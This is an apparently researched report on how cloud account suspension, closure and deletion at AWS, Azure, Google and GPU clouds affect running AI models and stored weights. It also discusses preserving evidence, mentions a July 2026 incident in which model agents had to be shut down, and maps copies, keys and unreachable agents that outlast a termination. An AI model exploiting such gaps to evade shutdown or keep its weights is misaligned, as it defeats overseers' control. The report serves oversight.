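In the example deployment, closing the main account covers twelve of the fourteen copies of the weights, six in each region. If the customer had instead had the bucket replicated to its second account, the closure would have covered only eleven copies and left three. Anyone counting copies should therefore sort them by the account that owns them. Keeping a copy in another account is a sensible precaution against intruders and mistaken closures, and is not a sign of bad faith.

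When a customer shares a bucket with a second account, the files stay in the first account and the second gets permission to read them. Its requests should fail once the first account closes, but AWS allows them again if the owner reopens the account. A copy stored in the second account belongs to that account, so closing the first does not affect it.

Accounts that share weights often end up copying them. Suppose a server in the second account loads the weights from a shared bucket in the main one. It then has a complete copy in its GPU memory, so it can keep answering requests after the main account closes, until someone stops it. If the server restarts, it has to load the weights again, which should fail unless it has a copy on disk.

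An operator can also do the reverse, running the machines in the main account and storing the weights in a bucket in the second. Closing the main account then stops the model but leaves the stored weights intact, while closing only the second lets the model keep running on the weights already loaded in memory.

A copy in the second account may be encrypted with a key that the customer keeps in the main account. The copy survives the main account's closure, but if AWS's rule about outside requests also applies to the key, the second account can no longer decrypt the copy. Reopening the main account would make it readable again, so an investigator should count it as a surviving copy until the key is permanently deleted.

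### The UniSuper deletion

In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted a large part of UniSuper's computer systems. UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Nobody had terminated its account, but the incident shows that replicas meant to back each other up can be deleted together.

According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, the fund had replaced two Melbourne data centres with private clouds on Google Cloud VMware Engine, a service that runs a customer's virtual machines on Google's hardware using VMware software. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) says that Google staff left one field blank when they set up one of the private clouds with an internal tool in early 2023. The system then gave the private cloud a fixed one-year term, a default that nobody knew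 about, and deleted it when the year was up.

UniSuper got no warning because Google would have sent one only if the customer had requested the deletion. Google says its services have strong safeguards, including "soft delete" (deletion that can be undone for a while), advance notice and human checks "as appropriate", but none of them prevented this deletion.

iTnews reported that the fund's online services were down for nine days. Staff from both companies worked around the clock to rebuild the private cloud, restore its network and security settings, and then recover the applications and data. The private cloud had contained hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

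UniSuper and Google first described a wider deletion than Google did later. In a joint statement on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) and Google said that the fund had duplicated its systems in "two geographies" and that the deletion had affected both. They said backups with "an additional service provider" had limited the loss of data. On 24 May, Google Cloud wrote that it had deleted only one of UniSuper's several private clouds, which spanned two zones (separate locations within a region) of a single region. The fund's other private clouds and projects were unaffected, as were its backups in Google's object storage in the same region. Google credited those backups, along with another company's backup software, with speeding up the recovery.

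If the first statement was literally correct, one deletion destroyed replicas in two distant places, and a customer would need copies at another provider to be safe. The deletion never reached a second region if Google's later account is correct, so the incident is no evidence about what happens to replicas there. Google's account is probably right, and "geographies" may have been a loose word for zones. Google had an obvious interest in making the deletion sound small, but its account is much more specific, and UniSuper added a note to its own statement saying that Google's information "builds upon and clarifies" it.

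In both versions, the two replicas disappeared together, despite the distance between them, because they were parts of the same private cloud. According to Google's version, backups can survive in the same region as the deleted machines if they are in a different service. This helped UniSuper, which had planned well, but it is a problem for someone trying to get rid of an AI model, because deleting the machines that run the model can leave its weights in a bucket in the same region. Terminating the whole account would cover the bucket as well.

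### Listing the accounts first

Whoever orders the termination first needs a list of accounts. At AWS, someone with access to the management account can run a single command that lists every account in the organisation and its state. AWS marks accounts it has restricted as "suspended" and those in the 90-day grace period as "closed". An account marked "pending closure" still works, so it should stay on the list of accounts to stop. Older records can be misleading because they may use a previous status field, which, as AWS acknowledged, showed "suspended" for both restricted and closed accounts.

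The command cannot find accounts outside the organisation, such as one an employee opened with a company credit card, one that has left the organisation or one under a reseller. To find these, searching AWS's records for the company's email domain, payment cards and name on invoices works better than searching for its main email address, since customers normally need a different address for each account. Permissions are another good source. If the main account shares a bucket with an account that isn't on the list, somebody should find out who owns that account.

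Microsoft customers can miss subscriptions by searching only one tenant, which is an organisation's directory of users. Microsoft's *EA Billing administration on the Azure portal* explains that a large customer's enrolment can include accounts from several tenants. The customer's billing administrator may therefore have a fuller list than its security team. The security team may also be unable to cancel the subscriptions it finds, because cancelling many types requires a subscription owner's rights.

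At Google, the projects most likely to be missed are those outside any organisation. If the only owner of one has left the company, Google Cloud's support staff must try to contact every registered owner before granting access, and cannot grant it if an owner refuses. Contacting the owners can take up to a week, but a billing administrator can disable billing for the project in the meantime. Service accounts, which are identities that software uses in place of a person, are also worth checking for. A service account can own a project, and anyone with permission to act through it can give other people access.

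The effect of missing an account depends on what it contains. In the example deployment, the second account contains only a stored copy of the weights. If the termination missed it, no model would be left running, but somebody would still have 1 TB of weights and a working account in which to rent new GPUs. If one of the four servers had been in that account, the model would still be answering requests, at a quarter of its former capacity. If the missed account contained only agent software that uses a model at another company, the agent would keep working as before even if every GPU on the list had stopped.

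If the AI is doing damage, an incomplete list of accounts is still worth acting on. The provider can immediately suspend the accounts it knows about, keep their logs and use those logs to look for the others. It should close the accounts only after the search is finished, to preserve the evidence.

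## Whether computation stops at once

Suspending every account on the list does not guarantee that every machine stops immediately. Google and Microsoft say they shut down a customer's machines, but neither commits to a time. AWS's main pages on suspension and closure do not cover running instances, and its customers have reported different outcomes. Someone has to stop the instances separately to be sure that an AI system on AWS is off.

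### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft says that it "deallocates" the virtual machines in a disabled Azure subscription, meaning it takes them off their hardware. It says that billing stops immediately after a customer cancels a subscription, and that the cancellation can take up to 10 minutes to appear in the web portal. It does not say how quickly it deallocates the machines.

The portal's pages can also disagree. In a forum question, *Is virtual machine really really deallocated?*, a customer described a subscription that Microsoft had disabled, apparently for exceeding its monthly spending limit. One portal page showed a machine as stopped but not deallocated, while another showed it as deallocated. Less than 24 hours later, every machine showed as deallocated. The first page was probably out of date, but the customer could not check by stopping the machine again, because Azure rejects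 such commands in a disabled subscription. An owner who wants an orderly shutdown should therefore stop the machines before cancelling.

Under the rules Microsoft published in 2024, an Azure subscription with an overdue bill is at first "past due" and works normally. Its resources go offline once it is "warned", which means Microsoft will disable it shortly unless the customer fixes the problem.

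Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* also warns of a "lag in resource termination" after a billing suspension. Instances may keep running for "a short period", which Google does not define, before it has shut them down across all its systems, and the customer must pay for that time. An overdue balance may have a milder effect, such as slowing the customer's services or blocking new projects, so a model could keep running in an account already under payment restrictions.

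Suspending a Google Cloud account does not always disable every credential in it. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes three suspensions of SSLMate, a company that manages website certificates. SSLMate's software used identities in its own Google project to enter its customers' Google accounts, with their permission. During each suspension, these connections failed for nearly all customers, but one customer's kept working every time, even though it relied on an identity in the same project. Whoever orders a suspension should therefore have somebody test the important credentials. Ayer had almost nothing else on Google Cloud, so the case is not evidence about how quickly Google turns off machines.

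### AWS

AWS warns that an account closure can take several hours to reach all regions and services. Customers do not have to delete anything first, and the charges for their services "will restart" if they reopen the account. This suggests that AWS turns the instances off, since otherwise anyone who closed an account would get up to 90 days of free computing.

Other AWS pages are less reassuring. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* tells customers that for 90 days after closing an account they can sign in and "view resources that are still active". For its US government cloud, AWS tells customers to find and terminate everything that is running before they close the account. (At AWS, terminating an instance means deleting it for good, while a stopped instance can start again.)

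Two American universities that manage AWS accounts for their staff seem to disagree about whether closing an account stops everything running in it. According to the University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account*, services that were running before the closure will resume if the account reopens, which implies that they had stopped. The University of Iowa warns that AWS will charge retrospectively for anything the customer had not deleted, which implies that something continued. Both could be right if the instances stop and the disks remain. That is the most likely outcome, but it is inferred from billing advice, and it would be unwise to rely on it for a dangerous system. If Illinois is right, reopening a closed account could also restart an AI system without anyone deciding to do so.

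It is less clear whether computation stops when AWS suspends an account. AWS calls a suspended account "unusable" because access to it is restricted, but that description doesn't cover whether its machines keep running. The clearest statement is an answer on AWS's support forum, apparently from around 2023, to *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*. David C, writing as "we", said that the customer cannot reach running instances and that every command to AWS will fail. He added that AWS will not immediately terminate the instances and that usage charges continue. This wording would allow AWS to stop the instances without deleting them, but the more natural reading is that they keep running.

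Customers' reports do not settle whether computation stops at once. In *Urgent* (2025), a customer who had just paid an overdue bill found that AWS listed every instance as "running", though nobody could connect to them and attempts to stop or restart them failed. AWS allows up to 24 hours for services to return after payment, so the suspension was probably still being lifted. In *FOR TWO DAYS, MY ACCOUNT IS LOCKED AND EC2 IS DOWN*, a customer suspended over a payment problem reported that their instance on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, had stopped. AWS may treat different suspensions differently, or stop instances only after a delay.

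An owner who waits for AWS to suspend the account may therefore be left with machines that are still running and no way to turn them off. It is safer to stop the instances first. If AWS suspends the account at an official's request, the official should ask it to confirm the state of each instance in every region, because a suspended account may still have instances running. Even a direct command to terminate an instance can fail for a while. AWS acknowledges that an instance can get stuck while terminating, and offers a command to force termination.

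| Action | What the provider says about running machines | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Azure subscription disabled or cancelled | Microsoft deallocates them | None |
| Google project suspended | Google shuts them down | None |
| Google billing account suspended | Google shuts them down, possibly after a lag | "A short period" |
| AWS account closed by the customer | Not stated; billing rules suggest that they stop | Several hours for the closure as a whole |
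| AWS account suspended by AWS | Not stated in the main documents; a forum answer suggests that they may keep running | None |

### The Railway outage

The best public record of what happens when a provider suspends a large account comes from Railway, a company that hosts other people's software. It has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services, APIs and databases on it, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Railway rents machines from Google and AWS and also owns some, which it calls Railway Metal. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's main account by mistake. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives the following timeline.

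| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and alerts its engineers |
| 22:11 | The dashboard returns errors and users cannot log in |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:20 | The time that Railway gives for the suspension itself |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent request and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the instances are still stopped and the disks inaccessible |
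| 22:35 | Programs at AWS and on Railway's own machines start to become unreachable |
| 23:09 | The first disk comes back |
| 23:54 | All the disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 | Instances begin to recover |
| 01:38 | The network works again and visitors' requests get through |
| 01:57 | The systems that build and place users' programs are back, but Railway holds new deployments to avoid overloading them |
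| 02:47 | GitHub, a site that stores code, starts limiting Railway's requests, which blocks some logins and builds |
| 02:55 | Users can open the dashboard again |
| 04:00 | The dashboard, programming interface and logins all work; some programs are still recovering |
| 06:14 | Railway considers the outage over and keeps watching |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

Google cannot have suspended the account at 22:20 if Railway's alarms went off at 22:10 and its engineers discovered the suspension at 22:19. The suspension most likely took effect at about 22:10 or just before, and 22:20 may be when somebody recorded it.

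Google's machines stopped quickly, whatever the exact minute. Khanduri and De Arkland described the effect on programs hosted at Google as immediate, and the dashboard was failing within a minute of the first alarm. This is one incident at one provider, but it is much better evidence than the billing pages.

The machines at AWS and on Railway's own hardware never stopped. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* describes the programs outside Google as still running but "just unreachable". Railway's edge proxies, the computers that receive visitors' requests and pass them to the right program, relied on a system at Google for the list of which machine was running what. The proxies had saved a temporary copy, so for a while visitors could still reach programs outside Google. When the copy began to expire at 22:35, the proxies could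 no longer direct requests and returned "404" errors, which normally mean that a page does not exist. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program on Railway, in any region.

The length of this interval is also uncertain. TechRadar reported around 15 minutes, which matches the time from 22:20 to 22:35, but Khanduri and De Arkland also wrote that the network kept running "for an hour". Perhaps the saved routes began to expire at 22:35 and the last expired much later.

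A machine can still do a great deal when nobody can reach it from outside. Most of Railway's customers run websites and similar services, which are useless without visitors. An AI agent doesn't need visitors, because it mainly makes its own connections to a model and to the services it uses. Khanduri and De Arkland did not discuss outgoing connections, but losing a list of incoming routes would not normally block them. If one of the programs at AWS had been an agent, it could have kept working all night while every outside check returned an error. Someone testing from outside could not have reliably told it apart from a program that had stopped, and would have had to ask whoever ran the machine.

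Google restored Railway's account at 22:29, but the instances did not begin to recover for another three hours because the disks, machines and network all had to come back separately. Railway was still waiting for Google to confirm whether Google had caused the network delay. Railway had also lost its stored data about users' logins, so it sent GitHub a burst of repeated requests. GitHub limited them, which further hindered the recovery. A suspension lasting minutes thus disrupted Railway's service for about eight hours, and a provider should weigh that before suspending a whole account on weak evidence.

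Google had acted automatically against many accounts at once. TechRadar reported that Google was responding to a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users, but Khanduri and De Arkland said that Google had not contacted individual customers beforehand. Railway accepted responsibility for letting one provider's decision take down everything, and said it would spread its databases across AWS and its own machines and keep Google only as a backup. Those changes make sense for Railway's customers, but they also mean that suspending Railway's Google account in future should stop much less.

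### What a stop destroys and what it leaves

AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works* lists three things that an instance loses when it stops: the contents of main memory, the data on local disks, and its automatically assigned public network address. The instance keeps its attached disks, their contents, and its network interfaces. Similarly, according to an older Microsoft post, deallocating an Azure machine leaves its system and data disks intact but releases the temporary disk, whose contents may be lost.

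In the example deployment, stopping all four servers would clear the weights from their GPU memory, leaving ten of the fourteen copies. The model would be out of service, but anyone who could restart the servers could bring it back.

A training run loses the work since its last checkpoint. Suppose a run uses 512 GPUs, in 64 servers of eight, and saves a checkpoint every hour. The worst moment to stop is just before a save, which costs

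512 GPUs × 1 hour = 512 GPU-hours.

If the stop is equally likely to come at any moment, the average loss is 256 GPU-hours, half the maximum. Over 30 days the run would use 368,640 GPU-hours, so even the worst case wastes about 0.14% of it. Stopping a training run is therefore a poor way to set back a developer who can start again, and a mistaken stop does little damage to the run. Waiting for the machines to return will usually delay the run more than redoing the lost work.

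The limit of 512 GPU-hours assumes that saving takes no time. If the servers take 10 minutes to write each checkpoint and keep training during that time, a stop just before the write finishes loses up to 70 minutes of work, or about 597 GPU-hours. The checkpoint must also be stored somewhere that outlasts the machine. If the servers save to local disks every hour but copy a checkpoint to a bucket only once a day, the loss could reach 24 × 512 = 12,288 GPU-hours.

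Interrupting training is easier than taking a model out of service. The GPUs in a large training run usually exchange results at every step, so losing one server normally halts the rest until someone replaces it or restarts the run without it. In the example deployment, each of the four servers can run the whole model alone, so the model stays in service until all four stop.

According to AWS's *Stop and start Amazon EC2 instances*, a customer's stop command shuts down the operating system normally by default, which can give programs a chance to save their work. Programs may not get that chance when the provider cuts the customer off.

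An investigator may want the contents of memory, which could include an agent's record of its current task. AWS and Microsoft both offer hibernation, which saves main memory to disk before the machine turns off. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 instance hibernation works* and Microsoft's *Hibernation for Azure virtual machines* describe it as a separate command that depends on the machine's operating system. An ordinary stop does not trigger it, so someone has to request it before the suspension. If the AI is doing serious harm, saving the memory is probably not worth the delay.

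Google Cloud warns that after it restores a customer's billing, the customer may have to restart stopped virtual machines by hand, and cannot restart those with local solid-state disks at all. Clusters run by Kubernetes, a program that distributes software across many machines, can take up to 60 minutes to recover. The need for a manual restart helps an official worried about an AI system, because lifting a suspension does not necessarily put the model back into service.

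### Stopping the work without closing the account

An owner or provider can also revoke the system's credentials, cut its network connections or stop its instances while leaving the account open. These measures are narrower than a suspension and easier to reverse, but each leaves something running.

| Measure | What it ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | New requests made with those credentials | The machines, and any program that does not need the credentials |
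| Cutting the network | Contact with users and outside services | All computation on the machines, including a model stored there |
| Stopping instances | All computation on those instances | Other services in the account, and the owner's ability to start new machines |
| Suspending the account | At Google and Azure, the machines and most access; at AWS, access and possibly the machines | Everything outside the account |

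Revoking credentials is quick and often the right response to theft, but it does not turn off a GPU. Google Cloud tells customers whose accounts have been broken into to replace their keys first and then stop any machines they do not recognise. A model that an intruder had started on those machines could keep running after the keys were replaced. Revocation can also interrupt legitimate workloads. In October 2026, after a security incident, Railway told customers to replace Google keys that might have leaked. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) noted that disabling a service account may end access immediately but interrupts every workload that uses the account.

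Cutting the network is the fastest way to protect outsiders, and it preserves the contents of memory for investigators. However, the machines keep running, and the owner keeps paying for them. If the model and its agent are on the same server, they can keep working with the files there. Machines inside the account may also still be able to communicate with each other unless the cut covers their internal connections. Cutting the network is a good first step against a system that is attacking others, but only if someone then decides what to do with the machines.

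Stopping the instances is the only one of these measures that reliably ends the computation, and it works the same way at all three providers. Its main weakness is that it is easy to undo, sometimes by accident. Many customers use automatic scaling, which replaces failed machines and may treat a stopped instance as one, so the owner has to turn it off first. Anyone who still has permission to start machines can also restart the model, so a stop works best alongside revoked credentials or a suspension.

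### When the model and its tools are at different companies

Cutting off an agent's access to a model hosted by another company has a different effect from stopping the machine that runs the agent's software. Suppose the software runs on a small AWS instance and has just started a script that sends 10,000 emails. If the model company cancels the customer's key, the software gets an error the next time it calls the model, and the agent makes no more decisions. The script doesn't call the model, so it keeps sending emails until it finishes or somebody stops the instance.

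Stopping the instance ends both the script and the agent's software. The model continues to serve other customers, and the key still works for any other copy of the software. Neither stopping the instance nor revoking the key affects a job that the agent has already started on a third company's machines.

It makes sense both to cancel the API key and to stop the instance, but the order depends on who can act sooner. The model company only has to refuse the next request, so it can often act within seconds of deciding to. The cloud provider may take longer, especially if it is AWS and the plan is to suspend the account and hope that the instance stops. But the cloud provider can stop actions already under way, so it still makes sense to stop the instance after the key is cancelled.

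The companies were also separate in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI's models ran in its own research environment, while their agents acted on services belonging to Hugging Face and others. The owners of those services could lock the agents out but could not turn off the models. OpenAI blocked outgoing network access from the research workloads on 20 July and reported that all workloads using that family of models had been shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and inference on the main model on 25 July and shut down one more checkpoint, found later, on 29 July.

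## What stays in storage, and for how long

Stopping the machines leaves most of the weights where they were. In the example deployment, the main account still contains eight complete copies on disks, in snapshots and in buckets, about 8 TB in all. The provider will normally delete them after anything from a few minutes to most of a year, depending on the provider and on whether the customer left, broke the rules or stopped paying.

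### The large providers

AWS keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days and then deletes everything except audit trails. If a customer stops paying, AWS closes the account after 30 days of suspension and makes the closure permanent 60 days later, which also totals 90 days. AWS's instructions mostly concern unpaid bills, but they set the 30-day limit for suspended accounts in general, so a suspension for breaking the rules probably follows the same schedule.

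The customer agreement guarantees only the 30 days mentioned earlier, and nothing if AWS terminates for cause. A former customer must also pay its debts before retrieving anything. An AWS data-processing clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* gives the customer 90 days to retrieve or delete its data, unless the law or an official order forbids this or doing so could expose AWS to liability. AWS could plausibly rely on the liability exception to keep the weights of a dangerous model from their owner.

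Microsoft's retention period varies with the type of subscription. In 2024, Microsoft permanently deleted disabled Azure subscriptions after 1 to 90 days, and those cancelled by the customer after 30 to 90 days. More generally, Microsoft promises 90 days to customers whose cloud subscriptions end, except on free trials, so the shortest periods probably apply to trials and similar offers. The owner can also manually delete a cancelled subscription sooner. Microsoft's 2024 instructions give the earliest time for this as seven days after cancellation in one place and 15 minutes in another.

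According to Google Cloud's *User data deletion*, a project becomes unusable as soon as its owner shuts it down, and Google deletes it after 30 days. If Google suspends a project for breaking its rules, it waits nine months before marking the project for deletion and then about 30 more days before deleting it, although it deletes files in Cloud Storage, its object storage service, much sooner. Google sets no fixed period for unpaid bills, but it warns that it may permanently remove some resources if the billing account stays invalid for a "protracted period".

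Deleting a user's Google account can destroy data that suspending it would have kept. A project whose owners are all suspended still counts as having owners. If the owners' accounts are deleted, Google may mark the project for deletion immediately, unless the project has a billing account, recent activity or some other sign of use.

### Specialist GPU clouds

Companies that mainly rent out GPUs often keep data for less time. Runpod, whose customers usually pay in advance, stops all of a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero. It deletes any machine that has no network volume (a disk separate from the machine), along with the data on it. Runpod initially keeps network volumes but continues to charge for them, and may delete them too if the customer never pays.

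An official could destroy evidence this way without meaning to. Suppose a suspect has $800 of credit and is spending $80 an hour, the default maximum for a Runpod account. If the official freezes the suspect's payment card, the credit runs out in

$800 ÷ $80 per hour = 10 hours,

and any weights stored only on the machines go with them. The official should ask Runpod to preserve the data before interfering with the payments.

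Gcore can delete a suspended customer's GPU machines, snapshots and local disks at any time without further notice. It may keep network disks for up to 14 days, but does not promise to. Lambda warned customers in 2025 that it might delete a suspended account's files without notice.

Nebius is more predictable, since it deletes everything in a suspended account after 30 days. But when a customer deletes a disk, the data is immediately and permanently lost, so an owner who kept access for a few minutes could erase the weights.

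Data at CoreWeave could last much longer or be deleted almost immediately. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, allow a recovery period of up to 30 days after an account closes, after which the company deletes the data if the customer has told it to. The terms set no deadline for deletion if the customer gives no instruction, so the weights might stay there. But CoreWeave may also delete an account at any time for late payment. Large customers may have negotiated different terms. A CoreWeave contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* has a similar clause, but the public copy omits the length of the recovery period.

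Yandex Cloud deletes data sooner than Google does when a customer has broken the rules. *Deleting user data* (updated in November 2026) sets a period of 60 days for a customer in arrears and 7 days for one that violated the terms of use.

| Provider | Customer closes the account | Suspension for breaking the rules | Non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90 days | Probably 90 days; no guaranteed minimum if AWS terminates for cause | 90 days: 30 suspended, then 60 closed |
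| Azure (2024) | 30 to 90 days, or less if the owner deletes the subscription | 1 to 90 days, depending on the subscription | 1 to 90 days, depending on the subscription |
| Google Cloud | 30 days; some storage goes sooner | Nine months, then about 30 days; some storage goes sooner | No fixed period |
| Nebius | No recovery period for disks the customer deletes | 30 days | 30 days |
| Runpod | Not covered in its billing rules | Not covered in its billing rules | Machines without a network volume: none; network volumes: no fixed period |
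| Gcore | No minimum; network disks up to 14 days after the customer disables the service | No minimum | No minimum; network disks up to 14 days |
| CoreWeave | Up to 30 days, then deletion if the customer asks | Not specified | No minimum |

### What each kind of storage contains

Access to the data during the grace period depends mainly on the provider. At AWS, the owner of a closed account can reach its contents only by reopening it. Google locks users out of a suspended project. But Microsoft describes its 90-day period as time for customers to extract their data, so someone with a dangerous model on Azure might have three months to download it unless Microsoft imposes a stricter lock.

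The provider may also be able to read the data. AWS generally prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely and says it designed its systems to prevent this. CoreWeave reserves the right to read and preserve customers' information when it investigates violations or needs to protect the public. An investigator without a court order may therefore get more help from CoreWeave than from AWS.

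**Attached disks and snapshots.** Servers often load weights from attached disks, and a training run may save its latest checkpoints there. The large providers generally keep these disks and their snapshots through the grace period. At Gcore, snapshots have less protection than the network disks they copy, so a customer who relies on snapshots as backups could lose them before the disks.

**Local disks** may hold weights or checkpoints while a machine runs, but stopping the machine erases them, so they are usually empty by the time anyone asks about retention. Runpod warns that stopping or restarting a machine also erases its temporary storage. Neither the owner nor an investigator can recover a checkpoint that was saved only on such a disk.

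A **machine image** is a template for new instances, with an operating system and programs already installed. Some owners include the weights so that a new server is ready sooner, as in the DigitalOcean image described earlier. Whether the owner can still use the image depends on the provider's usual rule for the account. People searching for weights may overlook images because they think of images as software.

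**Object storage.** Finished weights and old checkpoints are most likely to be in buckets. A 30-day training run that copies one checkpoint to a bucket every day can leave 30 checkpoints, and the last few may work almost as well as the finished model, so an order to delete "the weights" should cover checkpoints too. Google deletes Cloud Storage files early, so an investigator requesting data from Google should ask for the buckets first.

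A customer can also set a bucket to keep earlier versions of its files. On Nebius, a deleted file is normally unrecoverable, but the customer can restore it if this setting is on. Azure has a setting that prevents files from being changed or deleted for a time. Microsoft warns that such files can prevent an owner from clearing out a subscription by hand. This would hinder an owner trying to delete weights, but it is very useful for preserving logs.

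**Encryption keys.** Encrypted weights are useless without their keys. If the customer keeps the only key on its own hardware, an investigator can't read the disks even if the provider preserves all of them. The customer could also destroy the evidence by destroying the key, without touching the cloud account, so a request to preserve data should always name the keys.

Logs do not normally contain weights, though an agent's logs may contain its instructions and much of its work. AWS keeps audit trails after an account closes, but a trail is only the arrangement that records events and delivers the records to a bucket. If that bucket is in the closed account, AWS may delete the records with everything else. Investigators should copy the records out, and it is safer for customers to send them to a separate account from the start. Nebius keeps its own record of actions on customers' data for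 24 months, long after the data is gone. That record would help to show who deleted a disk, but not what was on it.

**Domain names.** A domain contains no weights either, and it may disappear well before they do. After an account closes, AWS emails the owner daily for up to five days and then suspends any domain registered through the account. AWS then deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it to the registrar, depending on which company handles the registration. A stranger who later registers the name could receive requests and emails meant for the old system, including password resets for accounts that an agent opened elsewhere. If that is a danger, it is better to keep paying for the domain.

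### How deletion works

Data stays on the provider's disks for a time after a grace period ends. Google Cloud published an unusually detailed account of its deletion process in May 2024. Google first marks the data for deletion, normally within 24 hours of the request. To delete a whole project, it signals every service that holds part of it. Compute Engine, which runs the virtual machines, suspends the project's operations, and other services may hold the data for up to 30 days in case the deletion was a mistake. Google then sends a second signal to start the actual deletion and repeats it until every service acknowledges it.

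Next, Google removes the data from its active systems, the disks that customers' programs normally use. It marks the space as free and overwrites it as it stores new data. This generally takes about two months from the request, enough for two major rounds of clean-up. Until then, some of the old data may remain on the disks, although the customer cannot reach it.

Data stays longest in Google's own backups. These are copies of whole systems, made daily, weekly and monthly, and each contains many customers' data. Google waits for an old backup to expire and then overwrites it, rather than removing one customer's files from it. It aims to finish within six months of the request.

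Destroying the encryption keys is much quicker. Google encrypts stored data, and in Cloud Storage it deletes the keys as well as overwriting the files. Deleting the keys also makes backup copies unreadable, even if the backups won't expire for months. For terabytes of weights spread over many disks, this is the only practical way to make all the copies useless at about the same time. It works only if nobody has kept another copy of the keys.

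Google commits to finishing within 180 days of a deletion request. If marking a suspended project for deletion counts as the request, the last traces of a project suspended for breaking the rules could survive for

9 months + 6 months = 15 months

after the suspension. Microsoft allows up to 90 days after its 90-day retention period, which also makes 180 days from the end of the subscription, and it includes backups. CoreWeave sets a maximum of 180 days too, but its wording leaves open whether the recovery period of up to 30 days comes on top. Nebius says it physically removes deleted bucket files within four days. AWS's page on closing accounts gives the day after which deletion starts, but no day by which it must be finished.

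Customers can sometimes have their data deleted sooner, which leaves them less time to change their minds. In 2024, Azure customers could cut that time to seven days by asking Microsoft's support staff to help remove a subscription. For Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft offers a faster process that deletes all user data three days after an administrator enters a lockout code. The owner of a suspended AWS account cannot speed up deletion.

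Google overwrites a retired drive with zeros and checks that it is empty, and crushes or shreds any drive it cannot erase. Microsoft erases or destroys its old drives under NIST 800-88, a US government guideline for clearing storage media. If staff follow these procedures, weights are unlikely to leak through a broken drive.

### What anyone can confirm

A customer can confirm very little of this. It can see that the project is gone from its list, that trying to restore the project fails, and that requests for the files return errors. It would see the same things if the weights were still in a monthly backup or on a disk that Google had not yet overwritten.

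A regulator with the power to demand records could ask when the deletion request went out, whether every service acknowledged it, when the provider destroyed the keys and when the last backup containing the data expires. The answers would come from the provider's own systems. A regulator cannot realistically inspect every disk in a data centre, and it would have trouble justifying the attempt because the same disks hold other customers' data.

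Providers offer customers audits of their procedures. Under CoreWeave's *Data Processing Addendum*, a customer can request certificates, summaries of audit reports and, up to once a year, written answers to questions. An audit can show that CoreWeave generally deletes what it says it deletes, but it doesn't prove that a particular set of weights was deleted. The addendum also covers only personal data, which may not include a model's weights.

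### Deleting the weights or preserving the evidence

People who want a dangerous model deleted quickly argue that every stored copy of the weights gives an intruder, a dishonest employee or the owner another chance to run it. A grace period also means the model can return to service soon after the provider reinstates the account. Few people would be comfortable with eight intact copies remaining in storage for 90 days if the model had, for example, been helping people build weapons.

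Investigators have good reason to want the weights kept, because logs can show that an agent broke into a company's network but may not show why. With the weights, investigators can run the model on an isolated machine, repeat the task with different instructions and find out whether it was pursuing its own goal or doing what someone told it to do. Other developers could learn from the result. An owner who says the provider accused the wrong customer may need the same evidence, and if the provider did make a mistake, it couldn't undo the deletion.

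Deletion also achieves less than it seems to if copies exist elsewhere. In the example, erasing the main account would deprive the investigators of their evidence, but the owner would still have the two copies outside it.

Preservation is usually the better choice, but it doesn't require eight copies. The provider could put one encrypted copy in storage that the customer cannot reach, give the key to a court or regulator, and delete the other seven. It should also keep the logs, the agent's instructions and notes, and any checkpoints from around the time the behaviour changed. If the customer was running public weights, only the customer's additions and a note of the exact version are worth keeping. Immediate deletion makes more sense if the storage is unsafe, for example because an intruder is still inside the provider's systems.

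A cloud provider's usual deletion deadlines keep running during an investigation, so someone has to ask the provider to preserve the data before they pass. CoreWeave reserves the right to keep data under a court order or subpoena, or when it is preserving evidence for a lawsuit it expects. Microsoft makes a similar exception where the law requires or authorises retention. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve the weights, but the cloud provider could still delete the data it holds when its retention period ends. An investigator should therefore send the provider a preservation order, or at least a request, on the day of the suspension, and list the disks, snapshots, images, buckets, keys and logs it covers.

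### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), has applied since 12 September 2025. Article 25 requires cloud contracts to give customers who are switching to another provider at least 30 calendar days to retrieve their data, after which the provider must erase it.

This period probably does not apply when a provider terminates for cause. According to the law firms Hannes Snellman and Loyens & Loeff, the 30 days start when the agreed transitional period for the switch ends. The customer starts the switch by giving notice, and the provider may not require more than two months' notice (DLA Piper, 2025). A customer that AWS cuts off for attacking another company has not given this notice, so it has no transitional period and the 30 days never start.

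A suspended customer might try to get around this by giving notice the next morning. DLA Piper mentions exceptions only for custom-built services and short-term tests, neither of which concerns misuse. It is unclear whether the provider would then have to hand over the weights of a dangerous model. A regulator that wants the storage locked would be safer relying on a binding order than on the provider's contract alone.

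CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum*, dated December 2025, supports the narrower reading. It deals only with termination by the customer, on two months' written notice, and tells the customer to export or delete its data before the end date. It does not set a 30-day retrieval period of its own. It applies only to orders placed on or after 12 September 2025, whereas DLA Piper reads the switching right as covering older contracts too. One provider's terms do not settle what the law means, and CoreWeave has an interest in reading it narrowly.

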